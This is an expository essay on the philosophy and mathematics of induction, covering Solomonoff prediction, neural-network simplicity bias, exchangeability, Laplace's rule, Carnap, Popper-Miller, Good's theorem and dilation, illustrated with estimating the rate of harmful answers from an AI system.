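The main argument for Solomonoff's method is that its total error is limited. Suppose a program of K bits generates the true sequence, and let the error on each bit be 1 − p, where p is the probability the mixture gave to the bit that actually came. The errors over the whole infinite sequence then add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69K. Hutter (2007) gives a short proof in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. The mixture gives the first n bits a probability of at least 2^(−K), because the true program alone contributes that much. This probability is also the product of the values of p for those bits,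 so taking logarithms shows that the values of −ln p add up to at most K × ln 2. The errors have the same limit, because 1 − p is never greater than −ln p. If K is 100, the total error is at most 69.3. Someone who always bets on the more probable bit therefore loses at most 138 bets, since each lost bet means an error of at least one half.

The bound limits how many errors occur, but not when. "Green until 2050, then blue" also has a fairly short program. If that program generates the data, the mixture will predict well until 2050, then fail for a while, and still satisfy the bound. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that successful prediction requires data sufficiently longer than the program that generates them.

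No computer can carry out the method exactly. For any predictor that a computer can run, Putnam's construction gives a sequence that always contradicts its predictions, and a computer can generate that sequence too. The mixture's guarantee covers every sequence a computer can generate, so no program can compute the mixture exactly.

### Which programming language?

Program length depends on the language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to the grue problem. In Python, two short lines print 0 forever, while printing ten 0s followed by 1s also takes a counter and a condition. The constant sequence is therefore simpler and gets more weight. But someone could design a "gruesome" language in which a single basic command prints ten 0s and then 1s. In that language the constant sequence needs the longer program, and Solomonoff's method may well predict that the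 eleventh emerald will be blue. Goodman made the same point about people who grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen".

Defenders of the method cite the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that no string's complexity differs between them by more than c bits. This holds because an interpreter for one language, written in the other, can be placed in front of any program. If c is 1,000, the choice of language hardly affects the complexity per bit of a million-bit string. But each extra bit of complexity halves a hypothesis's weight, so a difference of 1,000 bits can change that weight by a factor of 2^1,000, or about 10^301.

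The constant can also be as large as we like, depending on the languages. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that it matters whether we choose the languages or the sequence first. If we fix two languages, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero as the sequence grows. But for any fixed sequence, we can find two languages that give it complexities differing by as much as we like.

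Neth grants that all versions of the ideal method come to agree as data accumulate, but no number of green emeralds is large enough to make every version predict green for the next one. Versions that a computer can run do not always converge, so defenders cannot claim both that people can approximate the method in practice and that the choice of language eventually stops mattering.

Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), propose using a single unbiased language and suggest the machine code of ordinary processors. In a language invented so that the letter j stands for a long random string, "print j" is a short program, but its translation into machine code still has to contain the whole string. Using machine code therefore prevents the crudest tricks, but engineers designed processors for tasks people wanted done, so machine code already reflects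 human opinions about which operations are basic.

### Simplicity relative to existing knowledge

Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for an absolute measure. They let each program read from a store of everything the learner already has, such as its files and a copy of the World Wide Web, and measure only the program's length. They call this store, together with the computer, the learner's "information vantage point". The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a learner with internet access needs only a one-line command to get it, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

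They then compare Solomonoff's method, run from this vantage point, with any rival predictor. The loss on each bit is −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred, so improbable bits produce large losses. Apart from a fixed constant, the method's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the store. For example, a rival could win easily if someone had written next year's sports results into its code, but nobody can do that. A second theorem shows that a short program cannot be expected to produce such information from nothing, even if it uses random numbers.

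This better explains why f₂ looks contrived. With our background, we could have picked f₁ after seeing only f(4) = 4, and the other two observations would then have been successful predictions. We could not have singled out f₂ before seeing all three observations, because we built its formula from them. Someone whose textbooks had always featured f₂ could also have picked it early, and would then have had the same kind of support for it.

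The guarantee is relative, as Schurz's was. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the method will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. A learner whose store is full of errors gets the same guarantee as a well-informed one. When they address which language to use, they answer "the ones you have". They thus acknowledge where the bias comes from but do not show that the bias is a good one.

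Sterkenburg's chapter, which they cite, contains two criticisms that their proposal does not remove. The first is that the guarantee of correct prediction depends little on simplicity. The proof of the error bound requires only that the true program have some positive weight w, with ln(1/w) replacing K × ln 2 in the bound. Weights that favoured some long programs over short ones would also lead to correct predictions eventually. The second is that the advice to treat the method as an ideal and approximate it rules out no predictor that a computer can run, because we can always choose a language and a limit on computing time that make the predictor count as an approximation. None of these approximations keeps the universal guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that it is more useful to study which bias a given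 method has and where that bias is appropriate.

### What neural networks prefer

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable values, called parameters, and training changes them until the outputs match the examples. Modern networks often have far more parameters than examples and can fit almost any function. They still do much better than chance on new inputs, so they must have a helpful bias.

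*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) measured this bias in a small example. The inputs were the 128 possible strings of seven bits and the output was a single bit, which allows 2^128 functions. The researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity with a method from file compression. The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose.

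They then weakened the bias in one type of network by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common. They trained networks with the strong and the weak bias on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no mistakes on them, then tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A third learner, which chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit, did no better than chance, as the counting argument implies.

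Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. This was still too weak because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. Under the strong bias, the probability of each function roughly halves with each bit, which cancels the doubling. Under the weak bias, complex functions are so numerous that together they outweigh the simple ones. Because the researchers changed the bias and saw performance change with it, this is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, though it comes from a very small problem.

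In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson describes neural networks as having a soft inductive bias, meaning that they can represent a very wide range of functions and favor some without excluding any. Other kinds of statistical model can also have a soft inductive bias.

The meaning of "simple" is less clear here. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures from the literature. Some researchers call a function simple if it varies slowly, and others if it consists of few straight pieces. Sterkenburg accepts that the result of Mingard and colleagues may be significant but objects to treating their compression method as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. They found one particular bias, and we still need to ask which data it suits.

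A bias towards simplicity does not suit all data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews work in which researchers exploited the strong simplicity bias of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to construct noisy data sets from which transformers fail to learn. The bias can also select the wrong rule when the data are ordinary. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest total description, meaning the rule plus whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose that a simple shortcut gives the right answer in 95% of the training examples, and that the correct rule takes 200 more bits to describe. Recording the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the correct rule gives a shorter total description after about 700 examples. If the shortcut is right in every training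 example, the correct rule never gives a shorter total description, however many examples of the same kind we add. In experiments on a partly artificial data set, the networks moved from simple to complex features much as this theory predicts.

### Why a good record is not yet a justification

Some researchers think the success of simple functions largely removes the problem raised by the no-free-lunch theorems. Lattimore and Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), argue for a universal bias that would work on all problems with compressible structure. Goldblum and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), argue that real data sets tend to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward low complexity too, so one kind of network can succeed in many fields.

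This plausibly explains past success, but using it to predict success on the next problem is itself an induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues object that the count for series of problems applies to it. The record supports the hypothesis that simple functions generally predict well, but it fits equally well with the hypothesis that they predict well on the problems people have given networks so far. The second hypothesis is much less far-fetched than grue, because researchers choose which problems to work on and tend to keep the network designs that do well on them.

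We can still reasonably rely on the bias when we have reason to think that a new problem resembles the old ones in the respects that made simple functions work. For the company's bank transfers, we need to know something about transfers and how the system handles them, no matter how many earlier problems networks did well on.

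## Probability rules for predicting the next case

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule compared only two rates of harmful answers. A company that wants a probability for the next answer would rather consider every possible rate. To do so, it must assume that a single unknown rate governs both the 1,000 answers it has read and the next one. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that this assumption amounts to judging that the order of the answers doesn't affect their probability.

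### Exchangeability

A person who judges a series of cases exchangeable considers every ordering of them equally probable. If one of three answers is harmful, for example, it must be equally likely to come first, second or third. As Howson (2000) states the condition in *Hume's Problem*, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many outcomes of each type it contains.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin without knowing which way it is biased. Ten heads in a row make heads more probable on the next toss, so for this person the tosses are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because the order of the heads and tails doesn't affect the probabilities this person assigns.

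De Finetti's representation theorem is about series that could continue forever. We write 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let s be the number of 1s among the first n answers. If someone judges the series exchangeable, there is a way to weight the rates p between 0 and 1 such that, for every n,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dμ(p)

μ stands for the weights. If the answers were independent and we knew the rate p of harmless ones, this sequence would have probability p^s (1 − p)^(n−s). The integral averages that probability over all rates. So anyone who judges the answers exchangeable must predict as if each were an independent draw at a fixed but unknown rate, with μ as their prior over the rate. Bayes' rule then updates μ as answers come in. According to lecture notes from Imperial College London, p is the value that the proportion of 1s approaches in the long run.

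(The theorem can fail for short series. If an urn holds one white and one black ball and someone draws both, the two orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of fixed rates makes it impossible to draw white twice and also impossible to draw black twice.)

The inductive assumption is the judgement that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. This is plausible for a request that arrives this afternoon from the same users. If the company also included bank transfers in the series, its 1,000 clean answers would count as evidence about transfers as much as about programming questions. The formula would still give a result, because the choice of which cases belong together is made before it is applied.

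The grue example shows that we cannot avoid the choice by judging everything exchangeable. If all emeralds, including those first examined after 2050, are exchangeable with respect to green, then finding green emeralds before 2050 makes green ones more probable after it. If they are exchangeable with respect to grue, the same findings make blue ones more probable after 2050. Someone who holds both judgements must treat each emerald's colour as an independent toss of a fair coin, so no emerald is evidence about any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) states more generally that it is trivial to respect some symmetry but contradictory to respect them all.

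### Laplace's rule of succession

Exchangeability alone does not determine the probability of the next case, because it does not specify the prior. For example, a prior that puts all its weight on a rate of one half keeps the probability for the next answer at 50% whatever the earlier answers were, as in the oatmeal example.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave every possible rate of harmless answers equal weight. The number of harmless answers among n is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n, so the probability that all n answers are harmless is 1/(n + 1). Likewise, the probability that all n + 1 answers are harmless is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability that the next answer is harmless after n harmless ones, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

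If only s of the n answers were harmless, we also have to count orders. Write C(n, s) for the number of ways to place s harmless answers among n. One particular order has probability 1/((n + 1) × C(n, s)), and the same order followed by another harmless answer has probability 1/((n + 2) × C(n + 1, s + 1)). Since C(n + 1, s + 1) is C(n, s) × (n + 1)/(s + 1), the division gives Laplace's rule of succession:

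probability that the next answer is harmless = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

The chance that the next m answers are all harmless after n harmless ones follows in the same way. It is 1/(n + m + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1), or

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean tests, this gives about 0.999 for the next answer, 0.50 for the next 1,000 and 0.001 for the next million.

Because the rate is unknown, each further harmless answer makes the following ones more probable. Multiplying 0.999 by itself would therefore make the last two figures too low, giving 0.37 for the next 1,000 answers and about 10^−434 for the next million. Under the rule, the expected number of harmful answers in the next million is still about 1,000.

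Frequentist statisticians, who use probability only for the frequencies of repeatable events, don't put a prior on the rate. They ask which rates would have made the observed result very unlikely. If the rate of harmful answers is r, the probability of n clean answers in a row is (1 − r)^n, which is below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. After 1,000 clean answers, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million. Laplace's prior gives almost the same result, a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below 0.3%. The frequentist 95% instead describes the method, which gives a bound at least as high as the true rate in at least 95% of samples. It is not a probability about this system's rate. Neither calculation covers requests from a different source.

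### The principle of indifference

Laplace gave possibilities equal weights when he knew of no reason to favour one over another. Keynes later called this rule the principle of indifference. It works well for a prize behind one of three doors, but Keynes pointed out that it gives absurd results for a book whose colour we don't know. If "red" and "not red" each get a probability of one half, then so do "blue" and "not blue", and "yellow" and "not yellow". The probabilities of the three colours then add up to 1.5, but the total can't be more than 1.

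The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical example in the 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a chord, a straight line between two points of the circle, at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three answers:

- Start the chord at a corner of the triangle and treat every endpoint on the circle as equally probable. The chord is longer than a side if it ends on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
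- Fix the chord's direction and treat every distance from the centre as equally probable. The chord is longer if that distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Treat every position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle as equally probable. The chord is longer if the midpoint lies in the inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

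Many people rightly reply that the question is incomplete, because "at random" does not specify a way of drawing. But the principle of indifference was meant for people who do not know how the draw is made. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that we assign the same probabilities to any two problems in which we have the same knowledge, which sometimes leaves only one possible assignment. Keynes limited the principle to a finite number of alternatives that we cannot split further. This removes the paradox but also rules out Laplace's prior, since we can always split a range of rates.

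The company's figures depend on the same kind of choice. Suppose a harmful answer requires two independent slips, each with the same unknown probability q, so that the rate of harm is q². If the company treats all values of q as equally likely, instead of all values of the rate, the chance that the next answer is harmful after 1,000 clean ones is one in 2,003, compared with one in 1,002 under Laplace's rule. The chance that the next million answers are all clean rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Arguments that count the possible goals of a future AI system also depend on a choice of what to count.

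Ignorance about particles isn't enough to determine which possibilities are equally probable, so physicists had to find out by experiment for each kind of particle. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If we give equal probability to each of the four assignments of particles to states, the chance that both are in the first state is 1/4. If we instead give equal probability to each possible number of particles in the first state (zero, one or two), as Laplace's prior does, the chance is 1/3. Photons follow the second pattern, electrons follow a third, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no known particles follow the first.

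### Carnap's continuum

Carnap hoped for a logic of induction in which the meanings of the sentences alone determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He ended up with infinitely many candidates. Suppose cases fall into k kinds, and s of the n observed cases were of the kind that interests us. The probability that the next case is of that kind is then

(s + λ/k)/(n + λ)

where λ is a number that the user chooses. The formula treats the user as if they had seen λ extra cases, spread evenly over the k kinds, before the real ones. A larger λ therefore means slower learning, though for any fixed λ the effect fades as n grows.

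With two kinds and λ = 2, this is Laplace's rule. With λ = 0, it is Reichenbach's straight rule, and a single harmless answer makes the company certain that the next will be harmless too. Carnap rejected λ = 0 because such certainty is unreasonable after a small sample. With λ = 1,000, the company would be only 75% confident after its 1,000 harmless answers. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 50% whatever the company observes.

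Every positive value of λ satisfies the probability axioms and Carnap's further conditions, so logic does not fix λ. Some of those conditions are symmetry requirements, which are not themselves logical truths. Which value predicts well depends on the world. A small λ suits a population whose members are nearly all alike, such as samples of pure copper, and a large λ suits something like coin tosses. We could choose λ by checking which values have predicted well so far, but then we would be using induction to choose our inductive method. Carnap treated the choice as a practical one, and wrote that a scientist may change methods just as one changes "a saw or an automobile". This is sensible advice to a scientist, but accepting it means giving up the idea that logic determines how strongly evidence supports a prediction.

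The number k also depends on how we describe the cases. If λ = k and the company sorts answers into "harmless" and "harmful", the chance that the next answer is harmful after 1,000 harmless ones is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. If the company distinguishes four kinds of harm, k is 5 and the chance is 4/1,005, or about 0.4%, although the 1,000 answers are the same.

### Laws about infinitely many cases

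Under Laplace's rule, after n harmless answers, the chance that the next m are all harmless is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which approaches zero as m grows, however large n is. So the law "every answer will be harmless" has probability zero even after a trillion harmless answers. The same is true for every positive λ. After n harmless answers, the chance that the next is harmful shrinks only about as fast as 1/n, and these chances add up without limit, so a harmful answer is certain to come eventually.

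Keynes took "all A are B" to mean only that any given A is probably B, and someone who cares about the next thousand cases may never need a stronger claim. But many philosophers object to the conclusion that no number of experiments could make it even slightly probable that all copper conducts electricity.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys's remedy was to give laws positive probability from the start, with more for simpler laws. He measured simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters in a law's equation. Suppose the company gives a 10% prior to the law that the system never answers such requests harmfully, and spreads the other 90% over the rates as Laplace did. The law makes 1,000 clean answers certain, while Laplace's prior gives them a probability of 1/1,001, so the likelihood ratio is 1,001. The odds of the law rise from 1:9 to about 111:1, a probability of 99.1%. The chance that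 the next million answers are all clean is then about 99%, compared with 0.1% under Laplace's rule alone. With a prior of one in a million for the law, it would be about 0.2%. All three priors give at least a 99.9% chance that the next answer is clean. The company therefore learns a good deal about the next answer from the test, but its forecast for the next million depends mostly on the prior probability it gave the law.

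Howson considers whether such priors refute Hume. If a law has any positive prior, enough favourable cases will bring the probability that the next case is favourable as close to 1 as we like. Such priors even seem to solve the grue problem. Suppose we give positive probability to "all emeralds are green" and to a grue hypothesis for every possible date of change. The probabilities of these infinitely many grue hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so those with late enough dates must be less probable than "all green". Once observation has ruled out the earlier dates, "all green" is the most probable hypothesis left.

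But the result depends on giving "all green" a positive prior, and we cannot do the same for every hypothesis. At most ten mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability of 10% or more, at most a hundred can have 1% or more, and so on. We can therefore put the hypotheses with positive probability in a numbered list, even if the list is endless. No such list can contain all the possible infinite sequences of green and blue emeralds, so every prior gives almost all of them zero probability. One could consider only the sequences that some computer program generates, as Solomonoff did. Howson calls this kind of restriction arbitrary. It is at least a substantive assumption about emeralds, of the kind Hume said every induction needs.

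### Popper and Miller's argument

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, made the stronger claim that evidence never gives inductive support to anything. They measured the support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h by the rise in h's probability, P(h|e) − P(h).

Let e be "the first answer is harmless" and h "the second answer is harmless". By Laplace's rule, e raises the probability of h from 1/2 to 2/3, so its support for h, measured as the increase in probability, is 1/6. The statement h is equivalent to the conjunction of "h or e" and "h or not e", and the support for h is the sum of the support for each. e raises the probability of "h or e" from 2/3 to 1, which is support of 1/3, and lowers the probability of "h or not e" from 5/6 to 2/3, which is support of −1/6.

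The same loss occurs whenever P(e) and P(h|e) are both below 1. Before we learn e, "h or not e" could be true because e is false, and learning e removes that possibility. The probability of "h or not e" therefore changes by −(1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h|e)). Popper and Miller conclude that evidence e supports only "h or e", which e already entails, and always counts against "h or not e", which they take to be everything in h that goes beyond e.

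The mathematics is correct, and the main objection is to that last step. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains that many consequences of h, including h itself, follow from e and "h or not e" together but from neither alone. The first answer being harmless does not entail that the second is, and neither does "h or not e", which would also be true if both answers were harmful. So h goes beyond the evidence and its probability went up, yet it is not contained in the part that supposedly includes everything beyond the evidence. Popper and Miller accepted that there are such consequences, but challenged believers in induction to find a better definition of what goes beyond the evidence. Some philosophers have tried to provide one, but the proof fails even without it.

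Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, objected to the other half of the argument, the claim that the support for "h or e" is purely deductive. Entailment is all or nothing, but the amount of support for "h or e" depends on how probable that statement was beforehand. Eells constructed two examples with the same logical relations and the same 0.2 drop in the probability of "h or not e", but the probability of h rose by 0.1 overall in one and fell by 0.1 in the other. The difference comes entirely from the support for "h or e", so that support cannot be purely deductive.

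### What the axioms leave open

Evidence can thus raise the probability of something it does not entail. In the example, however, the rise from 1/2 to 2/3 came from Laplace's prior. If we had treated the answers as tosses of a fair coin, the same evidence would have left the probability of h at 1/2, and the probability axioms allow both priors.

Howson therefore compares the axioms to the rules of deductive logic. Deductive logic shows what follows from premises, not whether they are true, and probability theory similarly shows which opinions are consistent with each other. An inductive inference can be sound in this sense, but besides the data it needs at least one premise that gives some possibilities more weight than others.

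Suppose three people at the company have read the same 1,000 clean answers and each estimates the probability that the next million will all be clean. The first started with Laplace's prior and says 0.1%. The second gave a 10% prior to the law that every answer is clean, and now says 99%. The third also started with Laplace's prior but says 90%, which is a mistake, because that prior and these answers give 0.1%. To decide between the first two estimates, the company needs information about the system beyond the 1,000 answers.

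## Whether probabilistic reasoning measures uncertainty or reduces it

People use the phrase "probabilistic reasoning" for at least three activities, which affect uncertainty in different ways. One is stating a probability. Someone who says the next version of the system has a 50% chance of mishandling a given transfer has expressed their uncertainty but learned nothing new about that version.

Probabilistic reasoning can also update on evidence, which may or may not reduce uncertainty. The person who began with even odds between the low and high rates of harm became more certain after seeing the 1,000 clean answers. The person who began by giving the low rate a 10% probability became less certain, because the same answers raised that probability to 23%, which is closer to even odds.

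People also work out the consequences of what they already believe. The employee who said 90% where Laplace's prior gave 0.1% could correct the figure by doing the arithmetic, without reading another answer. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of π can reasonably give a 50% chance that it is even, and calculating it would remove that uncertainty without any new observations. Standard probability theory doesn't describe this kind of uncertainty, because it gives every mathematical truth probability 1. It describes a reasoner who has already worked everything out and can become more certain only by getting evidence.

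### Chance and ignorance

Even someone who knew the exact rate of harmful answers could not say whether the next one would be harmful, and not knowing the rate adds more uncertainty. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the amounts of uncertainty from these two sources in a program that predicts whether an AI system will pass test items.

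Their program represents opinions about a success rate as a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Laplace's equal weighting of all rates is Beta(1,1). Someone who starts there and sees eight successes and no failures ends with Beta(9,1) and gives the next case a 90% chance of success.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If we write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the variance of the next outcome is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. About 0.082 of this would remain, on average, if we learned the exact rate. The other 0.008 comes from not knowing the rate, and a long run of further outcomes would remove only this part.

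Whether the 0.082 reflects chance in the world depends on the process. Most physicists think that no one could predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay, whatever they knew in advance. A computer program that always gives the same answer to the same request involves no chance of that kind. Its successes vary because the requests vary, and someone who reads the next request may predict the outcome much better than someone who knows only the overall success rate. This variation is irreducible in a model with one success rate for all requests only because the model leaves out what the requests contain.

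### When evidence raises the variance

The law of total variance relates the variance before an observation to the variances that might follow it:

variance before = average variance after + variance of the possible new means

A variance can't be negative, so the average variance after the observation can't exceed the variance before it. The average runs over everything one might observe, weighted by how probable one considers each result. For someone with Beta(9,1) who is about to see one more case, the possibilities are:

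| | Probability | Distribution of the rate | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | | Beta(9,1) | 0.900 | 0.0082 |
| After a success | 0.9 | Beta(10,1) | 0.909 | 0.0069 |
| After a failure | 0.1 | Beta(9,2) | 0.818 | 0.0124 |

The average variance afterwards is 0.9 × 0.0069 + 0.1 × 0.0124, or 0.0074. But the failure raises the variance by half, because eight successes suggested a rate close to 1, where the distribution has little room to spread, and the failure makes lower rates much more plausible.

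Only a surprising observation can raise the variance. *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (Cook, 2026) proves that an outcome always lowers the variance of a Beta distribution if its probability beforehand was at least 1/3. If the unknown quantity and the measurement errors both follow bell curves, and the variance of the errors is known, a surprising observation lowers the variance of the quantity by as much as any other would.

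Whether the failure increased uncertainty also depends on the measure. In *Posterior variance*, Cook (2026) points out that precision, here a + b, always rises in the Beta model. It goes from 10 to 11 after either outcome. After the failure, the person has more evidence, so later cases will move their opinion less, but they consider a wider range of rates plausible.

Evidence can also show that what we want to predict is less stable than we thought. A reader's comment under the blog post *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) gives the example of an election forecast. One more poll usually makes the forecast more certain, but a poll that shows opinion is volatile can make it less certain, because voters may still change their minds before election day.

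### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, if looking is free and certain assumptions hold, we can never expect to do better by not looking, even though an observation may leave us more uncertain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits Hosiasson with a forerunner of the argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had another in an unpublished note.

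Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the theorem with a bet that wins or loses a dollar on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose you give the horse a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster offers you a free forecast, and you think there is a 40% chance that it will predict a win. If it does, you would give the horse an 80% chance, and otherwise 30%. If you bet only after a favourable forecast, you gain 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 24 cents, on average.

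The general proof uses the same idea. For each possible observation, you choose the act that is best given that observation, which is at least as good as the act you would have chosen without looking. The average over all possible observations is therefore at least as good too. The theorem guarantees only the expected result, so a tip may still be wrong and cost you a dollar.

Good assumed that people maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, and know in advance that they will do so. "Free" means that looking takes no money or time and gives up no other opportunities. Looking must also not affect the events being bet on. Good also assumed that the possible observations don't overlap, so that you learn exactly one of them for certain. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to some kinds of uncertain evidence.

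Ahmed and Salow argue against the assumption about overlap. They imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. If the hand is at 53, you can learn from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You can buy a bet on "odd" or "even" for 60 cents, and it pays a dollar if you win. Without looking, you would buy neither. But if the hand is at an odd position, a glance leaves two even possibilities and one odd one, so you buy "even" and lose. If it is at an even position, you buy "odd" and lose. You can know beforehand that looking will cost you 60 cents.

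The example works only if you can't tell exactly which three positions your glance left open, because otherwise you could infer the middle one. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. The example also fails if a glance makes you, say, 80% confident in the middle position, since you would then buy the winning bet. Good's advice seems safe for the company's tests, where a reviewer records each answer as harmful or harmless.

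### Dilation

Good's theorem assumes that each person has one exact probability for everything. Many philosophers find this unrealistic. Suppose the world's greatest boxer is about to fight the world's greatest wrestler. Someone with no idea who will win might give the boxer a 50% chance, the same as heads on a fair coin, though they know a lot about the coin and nothing about the fight. Theories of imprecise probability represent a person's opinion with a set of probabilities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The members all give heads a 50% chance, but the chances they give the boxer range from 0% to 100%.

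In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993), Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied a strange consequence they call dilation, in which the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the result of an experiment. Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, give an example with the fight and the coin. Someone tosses the coin independently of the fight. A witness to both then reports only that they agree, meaning that the coin landed heads if the boxer won and tails if the wrestler won.

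Let b be the probability that the boxer wins. The coin and the fight agree if the boxer wins and the coin lands heads, which has probability b/2, or if neither happens, which has probability (1 − b)/2. These add up to 1/2 for every b. The probability of heads given agreement is therefore b/2 divided by 1/2, which is b. Before the report, every committee member gave heads a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, each gives heads the probability they gave the boxer of winning, so the range for heads is now 0 to 1. If the witness had reported disagreement, each member would give heads a probability of 1 − b, and the range would again be 0 to 1.

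The philosopher Roger White considers this a reason to reject imprecise probabilities. The report seems irrelevant to the coin. And if you know that your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whatever the witness reports, it seems you should already have that range.

Dilation also conflicts with Good's theorem. Suppose a bet on heads costs 40 cents and pays a dollar. Before the witness's report, its expected profit is 10 cents. After the report, the committee members' valuations range from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of 60. A cautious person who accepts only bets that every member favours would then refuse it, and so should be willing to pay up to 10 cents not to hear the witness. Bradley and Steele (2015) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories now available.

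Defenders answer that the report is relevant. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, show that dilation can't occur if we know the event is independent of what we learn. The coin is independent of the fight, but it is independent of whether the two agree only if b is exactly 1/2. As for White's second point, the two reports lead to the same range but not to the same opinions. A member who gave the boxer 90% will give heads 90% after one report and 10% after the other, which still averages to 50%.

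Gong and Meng describe a clinical trial in which the widening looks reasonable. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, will receive different treatments, and a random draw decides who gets which. Before the draw, Oreta has a 50% chance of improving more than Tang, because the situation is symmetrical. Someone who then learns the result, but knows nothing about the treatments or the patients, has no basis for any particular number, because the 50% depended on not knowing how the draw came out. A person who kept saying 50% would be making a claim about the treatments without evidence.

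A harder problem for imprecise probability is that starting from complete ignorance can make learning impossible. The 1,000 clean answers favoured the low rate of harm over the high one by 2.7 to 1. If the committee's probabilities for the low rate range from 10% to 90% before the test, they range from 23% to 96% after it. If they start at 0% to 100%, no amount of evidence of this kind will narrow the range. The statistician Peter Walley accepts this and recommends starting with a slightly narrower range. This makes learning possible, but someone has to choose the ends of the range, much as a user of ordinary probabilities has to choose a prior.

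### Certainty about a wrong answer

Exact probabilities can also mislead when a model is misspecified, meaning that it contains no correct description of the process that produced the data. Suppose a company considers only two rates of harmful answers, 1% and 10%, and treats them as equally likely. The true rate is 3%, and a test of 1,000 answers finds 30 harmful ones. The likelihood ratio favours 1% over 10% by about 14 billion to 1. The company ends up practically certain that the rate is 1%, a third of the true rate, and more tests of the same kind would make it even more certain.

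*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general result that, under fairly mild conditions, the posterior narrows around the parameter value that brings the model closest to the true distribution, as measured by the logarithmic loss used earlier for Solomonoff's method. More data usually reduces the effect of a poor prior but generally doesn't correct a misspecified model.

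In this example, a simple check would reveal the problem. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding 30 or more harmful answers among 1,000 is less than one in a million. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the hypotheses in the model with each other. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) adds that settling on the closest wrong value requires the odd belief that the model is as nearly right as it could be, even after the data have shown that it is badly wrong.

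A model can also produce too much confidence when the right rate is among its hypotheses. Suppose the company's 1,000 requests were really 100 requests that each appeared ten times, and the system always gives the same answer to the same request. Someone who treats the 1,000 clean answers as independent concludes, with 95% probability under Laplace's prior, that the rate of harm is below 0.3%. The 100 different requests justify only a bound of about 3%. Jewson describes one repair, which is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1 so that the data count for less. A power of 1/10 gives exactly the right answer here, but we can choose it only because we know how often each request appeared.

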